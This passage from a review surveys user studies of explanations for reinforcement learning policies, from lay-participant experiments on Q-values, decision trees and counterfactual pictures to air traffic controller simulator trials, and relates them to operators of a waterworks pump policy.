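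Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built PolicyExplainer, a program that answers three kinds of question with diagrams. It fits a decision tree that agrees with the policy in at least 99 per cent of states, and uses it as follows:

- For "why", it shows the tests along the branch that applies to the current state.
- For "why not", it finds the nearest state in which the policy takes the other action, and shows the branches for both states.
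- For "when", it shows the three branches that cover the most states for that action. This answer favours common conditions, so it can leave out parts of the decision boundary.

Ten graduate students in computer science, with little or no experience of reinforcement learning, compared the diagrams with written answers from Hayes and Shah's method. The policy drove a simulated taxi. All ten gave the diagrams 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, and nobody gave the text more than 5. Several gave up on the text. But participants decided for themselves when they had understood an answer, and their understanding was not tested. Computer scientists are also used to branching diagrams, so these students were not really lay participants.

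Three HIV researchers also tried the program, using a policy that recommended drugs for simulated patients. They found it clear and liked being able to ask "why not". One suggestion was to show confidence values instead of Q-values, although "confidence" is also easy to misunderstand.

### Predicting the next move

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations that name the goal or hazard behind a choice. Alongside the policy, they trained an influence predictor for each source of reward. It learns in much the same way as a Q-value, but from the size of one kind of reward only:

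U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward from that source, and U is high when the source is near, whether it is a goal or a hazard. If a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the program simulates both routes, averages each predictor's values along each one, and turns the differences into a sentence. In one example, the program generates a warning that the route down passes dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

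The experiment had 81 online participants in four groups. They watched an agent travel to a green square past coloured shapes, some of them dangerous, and predicted whether it would go up or down. In the first trial, the researchers chose the dangerous shape after each participant had answered, so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer and, in three of the groups, an explanation. The researchers scored their predictions in the next two trials.

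| Explanation | Second trial correct | Third trial correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the goal or hazard | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Heat map of Q-values | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Only the difference between naming the hazard and giving no explanation was statistically significant. The heat map seems to have helped very little, since 12 of 19 people who saw it got both answers right, compared with 11 of 20 who saw no explanation. The Q-value explanation gave averages such as 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down. These show which route scored higher, but participants needed to know which shape to avoid.

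The best explanation named that shape, which almost gave away the answer, as the message about the switch did in the Sokoban experiment. Participants did not have to learn how close to a hazard the agent would pass before choosing another route, which would have tested their understanding of the decision boundary.

The sentences also come from the influence predictors, which don't always agree with the policy. When the researchers combined the predictors to choose an action, the resulting choice matched the policy's 72 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent where at least one influence was strong. In a second, more complex game, the predictors' combined values differed from the policy's by about 3 per cent. That error could still reverse a close decision, such as one between actions valued at 9.85 and 9.69, which differ by less than 2 per cent.

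### Finding out why an agent failed

Operators also have to work out what went wrong. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate a picture of the conditions in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. Their method has four steps:

1. The user names the action they expected.
2. A world model, a network that has learned to predict the effects of actions, works out the state that this action would have led to.
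3. A reverse world model works back from there to a state that could have come before it.
4. The program shows this earlier state next to the real one.

The reverse model learns from the agent's training records, with the order of events reversed, so its pictures should resemble conditions in which the agent took the expected action during training. As with the generated images of Atari games, developers would need to check each picture against the policy.

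In the experiment, 70 online participants watched a robot fail to make coffee in a simulated world. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely much on common sense. The researchers had changed one thing in each of four scenarios, and participants tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The control group of 33 saw a video and four snapshots. The other 37 also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot.

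| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An object the recipe didn't need was gone | 27% | 3% |
| A necessary object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| A necessary object was gone | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario, and the group with pictures took no longer. This is the largest measured benefit in any of these experiments, and the task resembles real fault-finding. But the design suited the explanation very well. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that any alteration would confuse it. A picture of the conditions the agent needed was therefore roughly a picture of that layout, and participants could find the fault by comparing it with the altered layout. The pictures usefully showed that the agent had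 passed its competence limit, but they did not teach participants when it switches between actions under normal conditions.

The first scenario may be the most relevant to operators. Even with the pictures, only about a quarter of participants realised that the agent had failed because an irrelevant object was missing. Someone who knows the task well might find this even harder, because they have good reason to ignore the object.

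### Judging whether an update helped

When developers retrain a policy, its decision boundary may move. Suppose a new version of the tank policy starts the second pump when the level is one hour from the low limit instead of two. If the level is falling at 0.8 m an hour, the two versions act differently only between 1.8 and 2.6 m. An operator who compared them at 4 m would conclude that nothing had changed.

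Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how to choose such comparisons. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava, and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed the ready-made policy that best matched the corrections as a replacement. Participants decided whether to accept it and repeated the process five times.

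One group compared the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group could not refuse the update and was told only that the agent had changed. About a third of the control group's updates did not improve the average score over 18 boards, so accepting every update was a poor strategy.

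When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the most different board chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for those who saw the same board again. The researchers had warned participants that updates could do harm, but the warning was evidently not enough. Seeing the same board again did help people judge the agent's play on that board. When an update improved play there, they chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those who saw the most different board.

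Finally, participants chose whether they or the agent should play a last round for a bonus. Those who had seen the most different boards chose the agent most often, although only the difference from the random-board group was clearly significant. This was also the only group in which participants who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who chose to play themselves. That difference in agent quality is better evidence of appropriate reliance than a high rate of acceptance would be.

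The researchers found the most different board using the same score that determined which policy was better. A plant's reward may not cover everything that matters to operators, so developers there could instead look for states where the two versions take different actions. This requires no score and directly identifies the part of the boundary that has moved.

### Teaching with wrong examples

People can also learn a policy from a planned series of examples. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, starts from the idea that each demonstration limits what the robot's reward could be. Suppose every move costs a taxi robot 1 point and driving through mud costs m points. If the robot makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid mud, m must be at least 2. If it drives through mud elsewhere to avoid a detour of four extra moves, m can be at most 4. The general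 condition is

w · (μ − μ′) ≥ 0

where w lists the reward weights, μ counts the rewarded and penalised events on the robot's route, and μ′ counts them on an alternative route. The two taxi demonstrations are on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and together they tell a learner roughly where it is.

Narayan taught participants the policies of two robots in small grid games. The robots followed the best policy for a reward with a few known features, not a policy learned by a neural network. Coloured shapes stood for things like mud, to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. Three groups took different kinds of practice test. The new elements, taken from mathematics teaching, were wrong demonstrations for participants to correct and requests to explain their reasoning.

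These exercises appear to have helped people remember the policy over time. Participants who reasoned backwards from the robot's behaviour to its rewards were the best at predicting its actions. Operators need to remember the policy because months may pass between learning about a rare condition and meeting it. To adapt the exercise for the tank, a trainer could show the pump starting at 3 m with the level falling at 0.8 m an hour, as an operator might start it by hand. The operator would then correct the example to match the policy, which does not start the pump until the level reaches 2.6 m.

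### Where ratings and measured understanding disagree

Several of the researchers also asked participants what they thought of the explanations. The table compares these ratings with the measured results.

| Experiment | Measured result | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Naming the hazard gave no significant advantage in prediction over the heat map or Q-values | Naming the hazard was significantly easier to understand: 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the heat map and 3.3 for Q-values |
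| Singh and colleagues | The pictures more than doubled the share of correct diagnoses | The pictures increased satisfaction and trust, and reduced reported workload |
| Solomon and colleagues | The most different board was much better than the same board for rejecting harmful updates | Satisfaction was almost equal, at 4.9 and 5.0 |

The clearest disagreement is in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues. On the question of whether the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent, people who saw the same board gave significantly higher ratings than people who saw the most different one. They had watched their own corrections take effect, which probably felt like understanding. Operators who complained about a policy's behaviour on one shift might be just as satisfied with a replay of that shift under the new version, and might learn just as little about other shifts.

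The gap in the hazard experiment may be due to the small groups. Each had about 20 people making two simple predictions, so only a large difference in accuracy would have been significant. The ratings don't show whether the explanation was better for prediction or only more pleasant to read.

Trust ratings are harder to interpret. Participants in the study by Singh and colleagues reported more trust when they saw the pictures, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios. Part of the survey asked about "the tool", which some participants may have taken to mean the error reports. If they were rating the agent, more trust would be appropriate only if they had learned when it could succeed, and a questionnaire could not establish that.

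These results support Gyevnar and Towers, who argue for objective measures, meaning tests of behaviour instead of self-ratings. They complain that researchers often don't involve people at all, and they describe tests for two kinds of task, finding faults in an agent and working alongside it. They would keep ratings as a complement. This seems right, because an operator who finds a display exhausting will stop using it, as some of Mishra's participants did with the text.

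They also call for standard benchmarks. Experiments currently measure different things (prediction, diagnosis or the choice between two policies) in different games, so nobody can say which explanation is best overall. Researchers also use the word "objective" differently. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for measures that need no human feedback, such as an agent's total reward, while Gyevnar and Towers use it for measures of what people do.

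### Lay participants as stand-ins for operators

Some of these results probably apply to operators too. Knowing how to run a waterworks doesn't help anyone read a heat map of Q-values, so a display that confuses lay participants because of its machine-learning content is likely to confuse operators as well. Professional training also seems unlikely to stop people from assuming that an update is an improvement. And if two displays together can overload a student who has eight minutes for each decision, they could easily overload an operator who is also answering the telephone.

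The main difference between operators and lay participants is that operators have their own strategy. Several researchers disguised hazards as coloured shapes or invented recipes with lava to keep participants' prior knowledge out of their experiments.

Results from the war game hint at how hard it can be to learn a policy that conflicts with one's own intuitions. When the agent's choice went against participants' intuitions about tactics, accuracy in all four groups fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At one decision point, 77 per cent of participants were wrong, generally because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or that threatened a friendly unit. About two thirds of the few who predicted correctly had seen reward bars, so the explanation may have helped a little. An operator's intuitions about a pump are stronger and usually better founded than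 a student's about an unfamiliar game, so they would be harder to correct with an explanation.

Participants faced little or no time pressure. Anderson and colleagues allowed 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. The coffee scenarios took participants more than three and a half minutes on average, and they had no other work to do and faced no consequences for taking longer. An operator may have to act while the level is still falling, so an explanation that works in these conditions could be too slow for a control room.

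Participants also had little to lose. In the update experiment, a good decision in the last round could earn up to £1. An operator who lets a policy empty a town's tank has to answer for it, possibly at an inquiry. It isn't clear how this accountability would change the results. Some operators might take over earlier than necessary, to be safe, while others might follow the policy because departing from it would be harder to justify afterwards. How often lay participants relied on an agent is therefore weak evidence of how often operators would.

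Finally, the games were simple. The agents had a handful of actions and usually a single clear goal, and the effects of a mistake ended with the round. At a plant, a bad decision can cause trouble hours later, and sensors may not measure some of the conditions that matter. Solomon and colleagues warn that results could differ among domain experts or where the stakes are high. Researchers could easily close part of this gap by giving operators the same kinds of prediction and comparison tasks with a simulator of their own plant, and by choosing test states from both sides of the decision boundary.

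## Experiments comparing people with and without technical training

A few researchers have shown the same explanations to people with and without technical training to see whether an interface that suits its developers fails other people, and why. The definition of technical training varies by experiment, from a background in AI to general computing experience. Most participants were online volunteers, and none of the researchers recruited operators.

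### Faith in raw numbers

In their work on *Frogger* explanations, Ehsan and Riedl noticed that people familiar with computing rated the explanations differently from other people, especially for understandability. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with one group that had a background in AI and one that did not.

Everyone watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. One learned policy, trained with Q-learning, controlled all three, and the robots made exactly the same moves. Only the text beside them differed:

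- The first robot's text gave a reason for each move in ordinary language. The researchers generated it with the same kind of method as the *Frogger* explanations.
- The second robot's text stated the move without a reason.
- The third robot's text consisted of the Q-values for the current state.

The researchers did not tell participants that the numbers were Q-values, or which number belonged to which action. For the tank at 3 m and falling at 0.8 m an hour, an equivalent display might show "30, 29.6". Nobody could tell from this whether the second pump was on or off, or when it would start.

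Participants judged the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance, and explained their choices in their own words. The robots made identical moves, so none could have been more intelligent than another. Yet both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and the group with an AI background was more inclined to do so.

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) trace this to two mental shortcuts. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical thinking. They voted the third robot the least understandable but also thought it more intelligent, and one wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Many couldn't make sense of the numbers yet but expected to be able to use them later to diagnose faults or predict behaviour. People without an AI background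 assumed that the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

The first group's hope had some basis, since a developer can use labelled Q-values to look for a decision boundary. But the numbers shown to this group had no labels, so their technical training had given them a reason to trust information that wasn't on the screen.

The evidence consists of ratings and comments. Participants never had to rely on a robot, so the experiment can't show whether misplaced respect for numbers would lead people to accept a bad decision.

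### Explainability pitfalls

Ehsan and Riedl call an effect like this an explainability pitfall, a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Examples include misplaced trust, a wrong estimate of what the system can do, and too much reliance on one form of explanation. They distinguish pitfalls from dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately trick people. A pitfall can become a dark pattern, for example if a supplier who knows that numbers impress people adds some to make a weak product look better.

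A pitfall appears only when people use the explanation, so developers can't find it by computing the explanation's fidelity to the policy. The Q-values in the experiment were the policy's real ones, but both groups still drew wrong conclusions from them.

Ehsan and Riedl propose studies with more kinds of users, training for designers and users, and designs that make people stop and think, such as "what if" questions. They did not test these remedies. At a waterworks, the interface could ask an operator whether the second pump would be on when the level is 2.5 m and falling at 0.8 m an hour, then show the answer after the operator responds. An operator who had been impressed by the numbers without understanding them would discover this. The exercise takes time and attention, so it belongs in training rather than on a busy shift.

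Developers could also test for the pitfall by including a meaningless explanation in their trials. Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no content raised people's trust. If operators trusted a display of random numbers as much as the real explanation, developers could learn nothing about the explanation's content from the trust ratings.

### Q-values and probabilities of success

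Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, compared explanations that gave a move's Q-value, such as 0.621, with explanations that gave the more familiar probability of the robot reaching its goal, such as 89.7 per cent. The researchers recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded those who finished in under five minutes, leaving 183. Participants saw eight moves by robots, including one real robot, and rated the usefulness of each explanation and their own expertise in machine learning from 0 to 10.

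| Self-rated expertise | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 2), 84 people | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| High (8 to 10), 22 people | 7.3 | 8.4 |

The researchers tested whether the average ratings differed significantly from the middle of the scale. They did not test the two groups, or the two kinds of explanation, against each other. This matters little for the low-expertise group, where the gap is more than five points. The one-point gap in the other group, which had only 22 people, is less certain.

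This is compatible with the robot experiment, in which people without an AI background were impressed by Q-values. Cruz and colleagues asked whether the explanation was useful, whereas Ehsan and colleagues asked about the robot. A person can find a message useless and still think the machine displaying it is clever. An operator who thinks this might stop reading the display but go on trusting the policy.

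The high ratings for probabilities need some caution too. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used estimates the probability directly from the Q-value:

P = ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

Here R is the total reward for completing the task, and the result is kept between 0 and 1. If R is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives 89.7 per cent, which is the figure participants saw. So people with little expertise may have rated the same information almost useless in one form and very useful in another. As with "confidence", an operator would probably assume the figure was based on past successes, but this method doesn't count attempts. A second method does use the robot's record, dividing the number of steps in successful runs by the total number of steps. An interface that displays a probability should therefore state how it was calculated.

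Participants with low expertise also preferred answers that compared two actions, as in "why not" questions, to answers about one action. For probabilities, the averages were 7.9 and 7.3, respectively. Participants with high expertise slightly preferred the single-action answers, by 8.6 to 8.2. However, the two kinds of answer explained different moves, which may account for some of the difference. Neither kind told participants what would have made the robot choose differently.

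### One policy in four formats

People's ratings of an explanation don't measure whether they can use it. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) measured both ratings and ability to use explanations in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, with 231 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 46 of whom reported some experience of computer science.

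The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Although the paper describes it as the policy of a reinforcement learning agent, it came from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had specified. It was a small decision tree, and the researchers presented the same rules in four formats:

- the tree itself, as a diagram;
- basic text, a paragraph that a program generated from the tree;
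- modified text, with simpler wording and indented lines;
- a program, written as a set of if-else statements.

Each participant received only one format. None of the formats left anything out, so differences between them could not be due to fidelity.

The experiment began with a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. Participants then watched four eight-second clips, predicted after each one what the car would do next, and said how confident they were. They repeated the predictions with the explanation in front of them. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence in a score:

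score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_b δ_b

The sums cover the four clips, where a marks answers given after the explanation and b marks answers given before it. δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence rating, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong about a clip with a confidence of 0.6 before the explanation and right with a confidence of 0.8 after it would gain 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points.

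People predicted best with the tree, getting about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the modified text and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. On the combined score, the tree was 2.5 points ahead of the modified text, and the program was 1.4 points ahead of it. The tree may have worked better than a paragraph with the same content because a reader can follow one branch and ignore the rest. The modified text apparently did no better than the basic text, even though the researchers had rewritten it to be easier.

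Participants rated the modified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program harder to use than any other format. One called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Developers who chose a format by its usefulness ratings would therefore have rejected the one that helped participants most.

The effect of format on both prediction and ratings depended on computing experience. Relative to the tree and the program, the modified text led to better prediction among people with little experience than among people with more. This compares the gaps between formats in the two groups, so it doesn't show that people with little experience predicted better with the text than with the tree. The text's advantage over the program in ratings of usefulness, ease of use and attitude was also smaller among people with more experience. The size of these effects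 is uncertain because the 46 people with experience were spread over four formats, about a dozen for each, and assessed their own experience.

People who had seen the car crash had a worse attitude to the explained agent than people who had seen it finish, although the same policy was driving in both videos. Their other usability ratings did not differ significantly, and they predicted the car's behaviour just as well. Trust may also have been lower, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the test. Tambwekar and Gombolay mention a similar experiment in which people who first saw a failure did make less accurate decisions. This is worth checking with operators, who often first hear about a new controller when it has caused trouble.

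Every group received an explanation, so some of the improvement between the two rounds may have come from seeing the clips again. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats. The researchers chose the clips to show different kinds of driving, not to test both sides of a decision boundary.

### Text beside a chart

Another approach keeps the specialist's chart and adds a written explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed people seven charts of types developers commonly use, including Shapley-value plots and heat maps. The charts concerned predictions such as credit risk, bicycle rentals and circuit-board faults, and none concerned a control policy. Participants saw each chart once on its own and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can interpret images.

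With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were larger among people who seldom used explanation tools. An earlier trial with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

The 128 participants in the main experiment were more educated and more familiar with explanation tools than typical lay people. The researchers recruited them online and excluded anyone with a doctorate to avoid highly specialised participants, but nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 59 per cent said they used explanation tools at least once a week. They were not domain experts, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that required no professional knowledge. The experiment therefore mainly compares people with different amounts of exposure to explanation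 tools.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the charts correctly, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Praise for the tool in the text may also have raised trust. The researchers had asked the language model to include relevant accuracy improvements, and beside the circuit-board image participants read that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. That image had the largest gain in rated understanding and one of the two largest gains in trust. A fairer comparison would have given participants in the other condition a text of similar length that described the task without recommending the chart.

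Technical experience doesn't always affect how well people understand an AI system. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to check an AI system that flagged offensive comments. The explanation highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each decision. The researchers measured both actual and self-rated understanding. Only age and openness, a personality trait, were related to actual understanding, while previous experience with AI was not. This is some evidence against designing separate explanations for people with and without technical training, but highlighted words are easy for anyone to read. Experience probably matters more with a format that people have to learn to read, such as program code.

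### Three ways an interface can fail

A display made for machine-learning specialists may fail other people because they don't understand it, confidently misread it, or read it correctly but find that it shows something other than what they wanted to know.

Suppose a display for the tank shows "Off: 30, On: 29.6", this time with labels, when the level is 3 m and falling at 0.8 m an hour. One operator doesn't know what the numbers mean and ignores them. Another decides that scores so close together mean the pump will start within a minute or two. A third correctly understands that "off" scored slightly higher, but cannot work out that the pump will start at 2.6 m, in half an hour. All three would do badly if asked when the pump will start, so developers need more questions to tell the failures apart.

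| Failure | Can the operator explain the display? | When will the pump start? |
|---|---|---|
| Not understood | No | Doesn't know |
| Misread with confidence | Thinks so, but is wrong | Gives a wrong answer and is sure of it |
| Answers the wrong question | Yes | Doesn't know |

The remedies also differ. A clearer format may help the first operator, and a warning about what the scores don't mean may help the second, but the third needs different information.

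Tambwekar and Gombolay asked participants how confident they were in each prediction, which provides some of the data needed to separate the first two failures. But their score combines confidence with accuracy. A wrong answer loses 0.2 points at the lowest confidence and 1 point at the highest, so a few confident mistakes can produce the same total as many hesitant ones. Researchers could report confident mistakes separately, since these are the most likely to stop an operator from checking.

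The experiments somewhat support the first explanation. People with little expertise in machine learning gave Q-values very low ratings, and people with little computing experience had relatively more difficulty with trees and programs. But low ratings are weak evidence that people can't use a format, since participants in the highway experiment rated the tree less useful than the modified text but predicted the car's behaviour better with it.

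The clearest evidence that people confidently misread explanations comes from displays of raw numbers. In the robot experiment, people with and without technical training both drew a conclusion that the numbers could not justify, and those with training were more likely to do so. Developers who test such a display on each other may therefore miss the problem, because they are prone to the same error.

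None of the experiments tested the third explanation. A test would have to keep the format the same and change the content, for example by giving one group "Off: 30, On: 29.6" and another "Second pump starts at 2.6 m", each as a single line of text. There is good reason to expect a large difference, because the two scores don't contain the switching level and nobody can read it from them, however well trained. The highway rules included the conditions for each action, and people could use them to predict what the car would do even in a format they disliked. For an operator who needs to know the decision boundary, the wrong content is therefore probably a more basic problem than the wrong format.

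### Training in AI and knowledge of the domain

Operators usually have domain expertise but no AI training. In these experiments, most participants without AI training also lacked domain expertise. No participant could have had professional experience of one of the tasks, fetching food across a river of lava. The highway task was a partial exception, because most people have driven or ridden in a car and have an idea of how a car should behave. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose it for that reason but did not compare experienced drivers with beginners.

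An ethnographic study cited by Ehsan and colleagues comes closest to comparing professions. Business analysts used a model's accuracy score to judge whether the model was good or bad, while data scientists used it to think about different types of error, such as false alarms and missed cases. The analysts' knowledge of the business did not lead them to read the score as the data scientists did.

Domain knowledge could make a display either safer or more dangerous when a specialist uses it. An operator who misreads "29.6" as a level in metres will notice the mistake at once if the tank is only 5 m deep, but may accept "2.6" without question.

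To separate the effects of domain knowledge and machine-learning knowledge, researchers would need four groups: people with both, people with only the first, people with only the second, and people with neither. Experiments comparing experienced air traffic controllers with students vary domain knowledge but leave out machine-learning specialists. If all four groups used the same display of the same plant, researchers could find out whether operators misread Q-values as the lay participants did, or whether knowing the plant prevents this.

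## Simulator experiments with air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. For en-route controllers, who handle flights at cruising height, this is usually 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to break both limits, and a controller resolves the conflict by giving one or both of them a new heading, height or speed. Often several resolutions are safe, and experienced controllers prefer some to others. They therefore compare a system's advice with their own opinion. Many experiments with lay participants were designed to prevent participants from having such an opinion.

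Three European research projects, MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS, used simulators to test automated advice and its explanations with air traffic controllers. The advice did not always come from a learned policy.

| Project | Participants | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden | A neural network trained on controllers' solutions, patterns in each controller's own solutions, and a conventional algorithm tuned by Q-learning |
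| ARTIMATION | 11 experienced controllers and 10 students in France | A genetic algorithm, with nothing learned |
| TAPAS | Spanish operational staff, number not given | Two policies trained by deep reinforcement learning |

None of the projects gave controllers a prediction task. Their results show how controllers respond to explanations, but provide only weak evidence of whether they learned where a system switches from one action to another.

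### MAHALO: three kinds of advice and three displays

MAHALO compared two ways of making advice acceptable to controllers. Conformance means proposing what the controller would have done anyway, and transparency means showing more of the reasons for the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment.

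Controllers first resolved 36 conflicts themselves, in six short scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and, once in each run, advised a new heading for one of two aircraft on a collision course. The advice was of three kinds:

- Personal advice followed patterns in that controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
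- Optimal advice ignored controllers' preferences. It came from a conventional algorithm that treats aircraft like electric charges, so that they repel one another while the destination attracts them. Q-learning adjusted the algorithm's settings, mainly the separation it aimed for and how far ahead it looked before ordering a turn. The aim was to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

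In the third case, the learned part only chose settings, and an ordinary formula turned them into headings. That should make the system fairly easy to explain, because developers could tell a controller how many minutes before a conflict the system orders a turn and how much separation it aims for.

The displays gave only part of this information. The simplest showed the advised heading as a line. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added text that included the target separation, the intended distance between the aircraft at their closest point. None showed what would have made the system turn the other aircraft, or turn the same one in the opposite direction.

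Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Controllers in Sweden could also reject the advice, which let them move the other aircraft. The simulator then paused while the controllers rated their agreement with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it.

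The researchers discarded faulty data from two people and analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Other accounts of the project give the number of controllers as 35 (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023, in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*) or 36 (Linköping University). The first stage produced 1,296 solutions, the number 36 people would give if each solved 36 conflicts, so a few people probably missed the second stage.

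### How controllers responded

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice when the display was more transparent, meaning that it showed more information. They found no significant overall effect of transparency on any measure, and the tendency was in the opposite direction. In one scenario in Italy, agreement with group advice rose as transparency increased, while agreement with personal and optimal advice fell.

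Conformance had clearer effects, but they differed between sites and scenarios. The last column of the table shows how far, on average, controllers moved the separation from what the system advised.

| Site and scenario | Agreement ratings | Average change to the advised separation, in nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimal higher than personal and group | Optimal 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
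| Italy, B | No overall difference between kinds of advice | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimal higher than group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimal 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group higher than optimal | Significantly larger for optimal than for the others |

Much of the difference between sites probably comes from the optimal advice, because the researchers gave the learning program different options in each country. In Italy, it aimed for a separation of 6.6 nautical miles in scenario A and proposed a small turn about 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden, it aimed for 10.7 nautical miles in the same scenario and waited more than a minute longer. Both answers were "optimal" only in the sense that they scored well on the researchers' measure with the options available, so a controller could reasonably ask how such different answers could both be best.

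The personal advice was also not closely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each one, so they looked for consistent patterns in six solutions per scenario. In Italy, controllers rated the optimal advice in scenario A as more like their own solution than the personal advice, which was meant to reflect it. The results for personal advice therefore can't show how controllers would respond to a system that really matched them.

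More data might not have solved this. A few controllers handled a conflict the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, so a system had no single solution to match. The average separation a controller leaves between aircraft may be more consistent than the choice of which aircraft to turn, and Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust that separation as a setting.

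An earlier project, MUFASA, tested conformance more directly. According to Westin and colleagues' summary, the researchers disguised controllers' own previous solutions and presented them as automated advice. The 16 controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded faster. This is good evidence that controllers prefer advice that resembles their own solutions. However, the experiment didn't involve a policy, and controllers' preference for advice doesn't make it better.

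### Lower acceptance as a sign of understanding

Westin and colleagues think that fuller displays made some controllers less willing to accept the advice because the displays revealed the system's goal. Suppose a controller usually leaves 7 nautical miles between aircraft and the system aims for 10.5. The turn looks sensible when it is only drawn as a line on the radar. When the text gives the target, the controller can see that the detour is longer than necessary, and reduces the turn.

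The same could happen at the waterworks, where an operator who reads that the second pump starts two hours before the tank reaches its low limit might object that one hour is enough. That objection would be better evidence of understanding than agreement would.

To examine this idea, the researchers split the controllers at each site into two equal groups for each scenario. One group's usual separation was closer to the target of the optimal advice, and the other's was farther from it. Some of the results fit the explanation well:

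- In scenario A in Italy, the farther group agreed with the advice significantly more than the closer group when both saw only the line. With the text, the order reversed, although the new difference was not significant.
- In scenario B in Italy, with the text, a typical controller in the closer group left the advised separation unchanged. In the farther group, the typical change was 2.57 nautical miles.
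- In scenario B in Sweden, again with the text, the typical change was 1.05 nautical miles in the closer group and 3.24 in the farther group. Both groups reduced the separation. Everyone in the farther group had a usual separation at least 2.9 nautical miles from the target, so a change of 3.24 is about what one would expect from people restoring their normal distance.

Other results are less convincing. With seven measures, three displays, two scenarios and two sites, there were 84 comparisons between the groups, and chance alone would produce about four significant differences. The researchers found 11. The closer group responded better in ten of these, so controllers' preferences probably affected how they responded. It is less certain that this effect depended on the explanation, because four of the 11 differences appeared when controllers saw only the line. They may have been able to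 estimate the separation from the radar picture.

The ratings of understanding are also a problem for the theory. If the text had helped the farther group understand the advice and then disagree with it, their ratings of understanding should have risen while their agreement fell. Westin and colleagues report that both tended to fall. In scenario A in Italy, when both groups had the text, the farther group rated their understanding significantly lower than the closer group did. The wording of the question may explain this. It asked whether controllers could understand why the system suggested that solution, and people often say they can't understand a decision when they do understand it but disapprove.

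The researchers could have settled whether the text worked with a short prediction task, showing controllers a new conflict and asking what separation the system would aim for. If the text had worked, the farther group would have answered more accurately than before while accepting less of the advice.

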